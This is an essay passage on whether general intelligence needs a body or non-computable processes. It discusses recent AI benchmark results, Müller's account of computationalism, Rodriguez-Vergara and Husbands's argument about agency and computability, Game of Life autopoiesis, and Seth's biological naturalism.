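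A system that succeeds in mathematics might still have narrow abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of breadth because it puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out what to do. When the test launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all of the environments and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the software around a model can affect its performance.

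The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, but such a rapid increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that lacking a body sets a low limit on what AI can do.

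If general intelligence means the ability to reason about a wide range of unfamiliar problems, these results count heavily against the claim that it needs a body. They count less against the Sussex group's objection to the "snapshot view" of cognition. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 acts, observes what has changed and acts again, so it is at least partly situated although it has no body. Brooks and the Sussex group had treated situatedness and embodiment as belonging together. The newer systems suggest that a machine can gain a good deal from interaction without a body.

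Interacting with software remains relatively forgiving because a software environment, unlike a busy office, usually stays the same until the agent acts. Müller raises a related difficulty for Legg and Hutter's approach, which assumes that an intelligent agent keeps choosing its next action. The physical world has no fixed set of actions to choose from. The "next action" may be to raise a foot or to go to the supermarket, depending on how finely one describes the behaviour. A computer agent avoids part of this problem because it works largely through commands that somebody has already defined.

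These scores therefore cannot replace a test of robots in unfamiliar places. The freelance projects can be delivered remotely, so success at them is weak evidence that a model could clear a stranger's kitchen. A fair comparison would put the same model in charge of a robot in houses it had never entered and score it against a person doing the same chores. If the model kept most of its ability, the body would look like equipment that a general intelligence can use. A large drop would support the Sussex view that physical competence is a different problem that reasoning does not solve.

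### Borrowed experience

A defender of embodiment can reasonably reply that language models learn from text written by people with bodies. Descriptions of kitchens, injuries, journeys and tools draw on billions of people's experience of the physical world. On this view, the models depend indirectly on human bodies, so their abilities do not show that intelligence is possible without a body.

There is probably a lot of truth in that, but it changes the claim to one that embodied creatures must appear somewhere in an intelligent system's history, not that the system needs a body of its own. The Sussex group cannot easily dismiss inherited competence, because its own first controllers relied on it. An evolved controller also benefits from trials it never underwent, but it inherits from ancestors with much the same body and then has to use that body itself.

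Borrowing from human experience also explains how a model can predict that a dropped glass will break better than it explains how a model can find a proof that no human had found, although human mathematics supplied the concepts and methods. Testing the reply properly would require trying to train a system of similar ability on data not derived from human experience, and a failure might only show that the data were poor.

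In the University of Sheffield's *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*, the roboticist Tony Prescott argues that language models capture how words relate to one another but not how they relate to the world. He would connect several specialised AI systems inside a robot so that they could interact with their surroundings. *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition*, also from Sheffield, reports a different claim by Prescott and his colleague Stuart Wilson, that disembodied systems are unlikely to resemble real brain processing however large they become. That could well be true, and the scores of 2026 don't refute it, because a system can do a job as well as a person without working as a person's brain does.

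Müller had split the problem of meaning in two. The easy problem, as he calls it, is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. An agent that reads a client's instructions and delivers acceptable work has gone some way towards solving the easy problem, at least where the words refer to files, designs and code, but its score has no bearing on the hard problem.

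This distinction is part of Müller's wider account of how computational theories survived criticism. He was writing two decades after *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book in which Varela, Thompson and Rosch argued that cognition depends on bodily experience. According to Müller, the defenders of computation made concessions and revised their views. Some kept the sequence of sensing, planning and acting, but only for conscious decisions. Others conceded that a computer's symbols have no meaning at first and tried to give them meaning through contact with the world. Still others gave up the idea that computation works on meaningful representations and held that operations on meaningless tokens might be enough.

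That last position separates a computation from the device that carries it out. Müller illustrates this with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. One device can therefore perform different computations. Very different devices can also perform the same computation, so if cognition is computation in this sense, no particular body is essential to it.

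Müller argues that we cannot conclude that computers are incapable of intelligence just because classical AI was wrong. He also warns that the failure of this argument does not mean AI will succeed. That was a reasonable position in 2013. The systems of 2026 have since provided much of the missing evidence about performance, but not by copying the brain's structure into a computer, which was the approach he discussed at most length.

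He also saw a weakness in his own side's position. A computer model of an apple tree grows no apples, because running the same computation elsewhere does not reproduce the physical effects. But a machine that carries out the steps of adding two numbers has arguably done the sum. Proofs are similar, since a proof whose steps check is valid whatever produced it. Walking across a cluttered room is more like growing apples. Müller leaves open whether cognition is more like growing apples or doing sums.

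## Computation, agency and the mind, 2024 to 2026

Müller asked whether cognition is a kind of computation. In February 2026, Husbands and Fernando Rodriguez-Vergara, a colleague in the AI group at Sussex, asked whether a computation can describe all of cognition. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026), they answer that it can describe a great deal, but perhaps not agency, by which they mean a system's capacity to determine its own behaviour to some extent.

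Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands developed the ideas together. Rodriguez-Vergara did the research and wrote the first draft, and Husbands supervised the work and helped revise it. Their 2026 paper extends *Strange (mental) machines*, a 2025 conference paper by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, which suggested that something non-computable might play a small part in life or mind. The 2026 paper adds a detailed argument about agency and evidence from the evolved transistor circuits.

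### What a computer can work out

A problem is computable if a finite list of instructions, followed mechanically, gives the right answer for every input. To decide whether a whole number is even, for example, a program divides it by 2 and returns 1 if nothing is left over and 0 if something is. The number π is also computable, although its digits never end, because the series

π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

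lets a program get as close to it as anyone likes. After 200 terms the error is below 0.01. Computable doesn't mean quick, and some computable problems would take far longer than anyone could wait.

Other problems cannot be computed at all. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a mechanical procedure can. Nobody can prove this, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. But every general model of computation so far can compute the same things, and neural networks and quantum computers cannot compute anything more.

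The thesis concerns procedures, and applying it to nature takes a further step. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth, who had earlier replied to Webb's criticism of artificial animals, distinguishes two ways of taking that step. A "modest" physical version holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system computes. A "bold" version holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system does, not only the functions it computes. Seth's argument is compatible with the modest version, and he finds the bold one unconvincing.

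A system is not necessarily a computer just because a computer can predict what it will do. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands illustrate this with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve; when it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. An engineer can describe this with equations and solve them on a computer, but the governor controls the engine's speed without solving any.

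The philosopher Tim van Gelder had used the same governor in 1995 to ask what cognition might be if it isn't computation. One could build a governor that measured the speed, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve, but Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands report that it would work much worse. Brooks and the early Sussex group drew a similar contrast between a robot that plans from a model and one whose sensors drive its motors directly. In 2026, however, Husbands and his co-author readily accept that a computation can model both kinds of system.

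### Self-maintenance on a ring and a grid

Enactivists, who hold that cognition arises from an organism's own activity in its surroundings, often contrast organisms with computers by pointing to organizational closure. A system has this property if its processes depend on and sustain one another, so that the system maintains itself. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so the reactions can continue. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production "autopoiesis".

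Feedback alone is not enough. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) gives the example of a house with a thermostat. The thermostat and the temperature affect each other, but neither the house nor the thermostat builds or repairs the other. Enactivists object that computers don't build themselves either.

Varela's own toy example, Bittorio, suggests that a computer can nevertheless model closure. Bittorio is a cellular automaton, a ring of simple cells that all update by the same rule. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a table with eight entries contains the whole rule. Left alone, the ring settles into a stable pattern. Varela placed it in a "soup" of random on and off signals, where any signal that hit a cell replaced that cell's state.

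One version of Bittorio has two patterns. A hit switches it to the other pattern, and a second hit in the same place switches it back. If the patterns are numbered 0 and 1 and the ring starts in pattern *p*, its pattern after *n* hits is the remainder when *p* + *n* is divided by 2. The ring therefore changes pattern after an odd number of hits but not after an even number, although nothing in the soup marks odd sequences as special. Varela and his co-authors took this as a minimal case of a system giving significance to its surroundings, but said that Bittorio has no meaningful experience. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take it to show that a system can have its own "interpretation" of the world and still be fully computable.

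Bittorio is an easy case because it never has to produce its own ring. The Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton on a square grid, is closer to what the enactivists had in mind. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the end cells have only one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three live neighbours and come to life. The row becomes a column, then a row again one step later, and this repeating pattern is called a blinker. Another pattern, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid as it changes shape.

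Randall Beer, who devised the falling-objects task, argued that patterns such as gliders in the Game of Life are autopoietic within the physics of their grid. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), he found that blinkers, gliders and still squares called blocks meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions. Their processes produce the components that keep those processes going, and they maintain a boundary. In *Bittorio revisited* (2019), Beer then worked out every way a glider and its environment can affect each other in sufficiently small grids.

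Some theoretical biologists, following Robert Rosen, maintain that no Turing machine can simulate an autopoietic system. Beer's patterns are evidence against this claim if autopoiesis depends only on how a system is organised. The question remains open if an autopoietic system must also make its own physical material, which a cell does but a glider on a screen does not.

Husbands and Rodriguez-Vergara used the same grid to look for the beginnings of agency. They presented the work at a workshop in September 2024 as *Latent Agency* and extended it in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025). They describe each change as

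(*S*₁, *e*) → *S*₂,

meaning that a system in state *S*₁, with surroundings *e*, moves to state *S*₂. Several different surroundings may lead to the same move, and the authors group these together because they are equivalent as far as the system is concerned. Suppose a pattern could meet 16 arrangements of nearby cells, all equally likely, and 12 of them would lead to the same next shape. The probability of that move is 12/16, or 0.75, and most differences in the surroundings have no effect on what the pattern does next.

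They call a system self-determining if it influences its own next state more than its surroundings do, and they compare the two influences using measures from information theory. They conclude that self-determination is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They also insist that it is not a mental property, which is sensible because even a few squares on a grid can be self-determining.

### Proto-cognition, cognition and mind

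These patterns belong to what Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands call proto-cognition, intelligent behaviour in self-maintaining systems that are not alive. Their other examples include chemical droplets that move by themselves. They reserve "cognition" for the intelligence of living things and "mind" for experience, agency and similar phenomena. They expect blurred boundaries between the three.

They therefore reject the view that only living things can be intelligent, calling it excessively arbitrary. They also think it sensible to remain agnostic about whether every living thing is sentient. Dogs and whales seem likely candidates, but sunflowers, bacteria and the individual cells of our organs are much less obvious.

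Husbands's earlier robots fit awkwardly into this scheme. The authors cite the first Sussex controllers and the ant that steers by familiarity as evidence that artificial systems can behave intelligently. But the gantry robot did nothing to build or repair itself, so by the definition it was not proto-cognitive, and it was not cognitive either because it was not alive. A language model also fits neither category, for the same reasons. The three categories describe stages by which minds might have arisen, and they leave out much of the intelligence people have built.

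The robots matter more to the argument as evidence that step-by-step descriptions can capture a great deal of intelligent behaviour. In the authors' account, minimal models of behaviour showed that "cognition is not computation, as originally purported, but it is computable". Husbands and his colleagues had once used these experiments to challenge classical AI.

### The argument from agency

The case for an exception goes roughly like this:

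1. A system can behave reliably only if its mechanisms are consistent. In the same state and the same surroundings, it will always do the same thing.
2. A computation can describe any consistent mechanism.
3. In a chain of such steps, each state follows from the previous state and the surroundings, so the system never has room to decide anything.
4. If all cognition works this way, in the authors' words, "our experience of agency must be false".
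5. So either that experience is false or something non-computable contributes to what we do.

The authors think it is no use looking for a special part of the brain that makes the decisions. If the prefrontal cortex decides, then it is the mechanism, and the same argument applies to it. If it contains some further decider, the same problem arises for that decider. A brain's ability to imagine several possible futures and compare them does not help either, since the imagining and comparing are also mechanisms.

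They prefer the second option in step 5, but offer it only as a conjecture. Perhaps at some stage of evolution living things began to exploit a physical process that no algorithm can capture. Any such influence would have to be extremely small, because a system whose mechanisms stopped being reliable would soon fall apart. They do not think that the brain solves problems that Turing machines cannot, an idea they consider even less plausible than the brain being weaker than a Turing machine.

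This argument confuses determinism with computability. Step 3 depends on determinism, the idea that the present state of things fixes the next one. Every step in the Game of Life follows from the one before, yet on an infinite grid no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. The pattern still can't develop in any other way. Conversely, a program can calculate the odds for a process that involves real chance. If determinism rules out agency, a non-computable but deterministic process would not restore it.

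Step 2 is also less secure than it looks. The authors treat the lack of room for agency as following directly from the Church–Turing thesis. Step 2 holds if a system has finitely many possible states and surroundings, because somebody could in principle list what it does in every case. But if its quantities vary continuously, step 2 needs something like the bold physical version of the thesis, which the original thesis doesn't imply.

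Real chance would at least break the chain, and the authors assume that radioactive decay is a non-computable physical process. But randomness would not give me control over what I do. If a decaying atom determined whether I raised my left or right hand, the movement would be unpredictable but no more my decision. Many computers already take random bits from physical noise, and this doesn't obviously make them agents. The authors suggest that cognitive mechanisms might exploit such events, much as evolution exploits random mutations. That is possible, but then the mechanism using the noise would be in control, and by their own account that mechanism is computable.

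I think their treatment of deciding is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. She compares the salaries, thinks about the commute, remembers how much she disliked her last manager, and takes the second job. If she had cared less about the commute, she would have taken the first. Her choice depended on her values and reasoning, so it is natural to call it deciding even if a sufficiently detailed computation could have predicted it. Philosophers call this view compatibilism when they apply it to free will and determinism.

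The authors would probably reply that this is only goal-directed behaviour, which they agree can be mechanical, and that agency also requires a mind. In that case experience is what's missing, and they have given no reason why a small non-computable influence would supply it. Our experience of choosing doesn't tell us much about its causes either. I can feel that a choice is mine without feeling that it broke a causal chain, so the experience need not be false if the process was computable. The authors also suggest that simpler forms of adaptive behaviour are not enough for reading a book or driving a car. Computers now do both, so those tasks at least don't seem to require anything non-computable.

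### Evidence from circuits, and the authors' concessions

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take their most concrete evidence from Garvie and colleagues' transistor circuits, which depended on one patch of silicon. Neither algorithms derived from detailed analysis nor simplified circuits reproduced the original circuits' behaviour. The authors find it hard to imagine how anyone could separate these dynamics from the material and show them to be computable. They raise a similar doubt about the noisy mechanisms by which cultured networks of neurons copied information to one another in an experiment that Husbands also worked on.

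A circuit can be computable even if it is difficult to analyse. The failures show that the researchers' models left out something important, perhaps many small electrical effects acting together. A more detailed simulation might succeed, or it might be possible in principle but require too much computation to run. To show that the circuit was non-computable, one would need to explain why no algorithm could work, not just list algorithms that failed.

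The paper calls its proposal a theoretical conjecture and accepts that nobody has demonstrated undecidability in nature. Mathematicians have proved that some models in physics contain undecidable problems, but those proofs rely on infinities. The Game of Life shows why this matters. A finite grid of *N* cells has only 2^*N* possible states, so any pattern on it must eventually die out or start repeating itself. A program could find out which by running the pattern for long enough. It is an open question whether real physical systems contain the infinities that undecidability seems to need.

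They also admit that science might be unable to formalise a non-algorithmic process in the traditional way. Yet earlier they write that cognitive hypotheses cannot be corroborated or falsified if nobody can present them computationally. By that standard their own conjecture would be untestable. I think the standard is too strict. Physicists test theories of radioactive decay by counting many decays, without predicting when any one atom will decay. A non-computable influence on behaviour could also be testable if somebody said what statistical trace it should leave. The authors haven't yet done so, and an influence small enough to leave the organism intact might be very hard to find.

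### Seth's case for life

Seth also doubts that computation is enough, but he writes about consciousness rather than agency. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He mainly disputes the assumption that the right computations would produce consciousness on any suitable hardware. He argues that there may be no clean way to separate what a brain does from what it is, whereas computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware.

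One of his examples is nitric oxide, the gas that inspired the GasNet. It spreads so freely that a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. Another is that some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which would tie their signals to their metabolism. Husbands's GasNets aren't evidence against this, since they were never meant to show that a simplified model of the gas leaves out nothing important.

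Like Müller, Seth points out that simulating a physical process doesn't generally reproduce it. He allows that intelligence may be different, because it depends largely on what a system does. A good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may therefore be intelligent. This position fits the recent successes of disembodied systems much better than a general claim that computers cannot think.

Seth's position assumes less about physics than the agency argument does. Even if a computer could predict every movement a person made, it might not be conscious, so he does not need to posit a non-computable process that influences behaviour. He also draws a more modest conclusion from evolved hardware. Adrian Thompson, one of Garvie's co-authors, had earlier evolved chip configurations that depended on the position of the power supply or the temperature of the room. Seth cites them as evidence that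 a function can be tied closely to its material. They support that claim, and he does not use them to argue that the function is non-computable.

Seth's harder task is to show that life is necessary for consciousness. Metabolism and experience may be tightly connected in animals because of how animals evolved, and something built differently might have experiences without metabolism. He acknowledges that his arguments do not disprove the computational view, and he allows that an artefact more like a living system than today's computers could be conscious. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are more cautious about the link with life, since they do not claim to know which organisms have experiences or whether being alive is what determines this.
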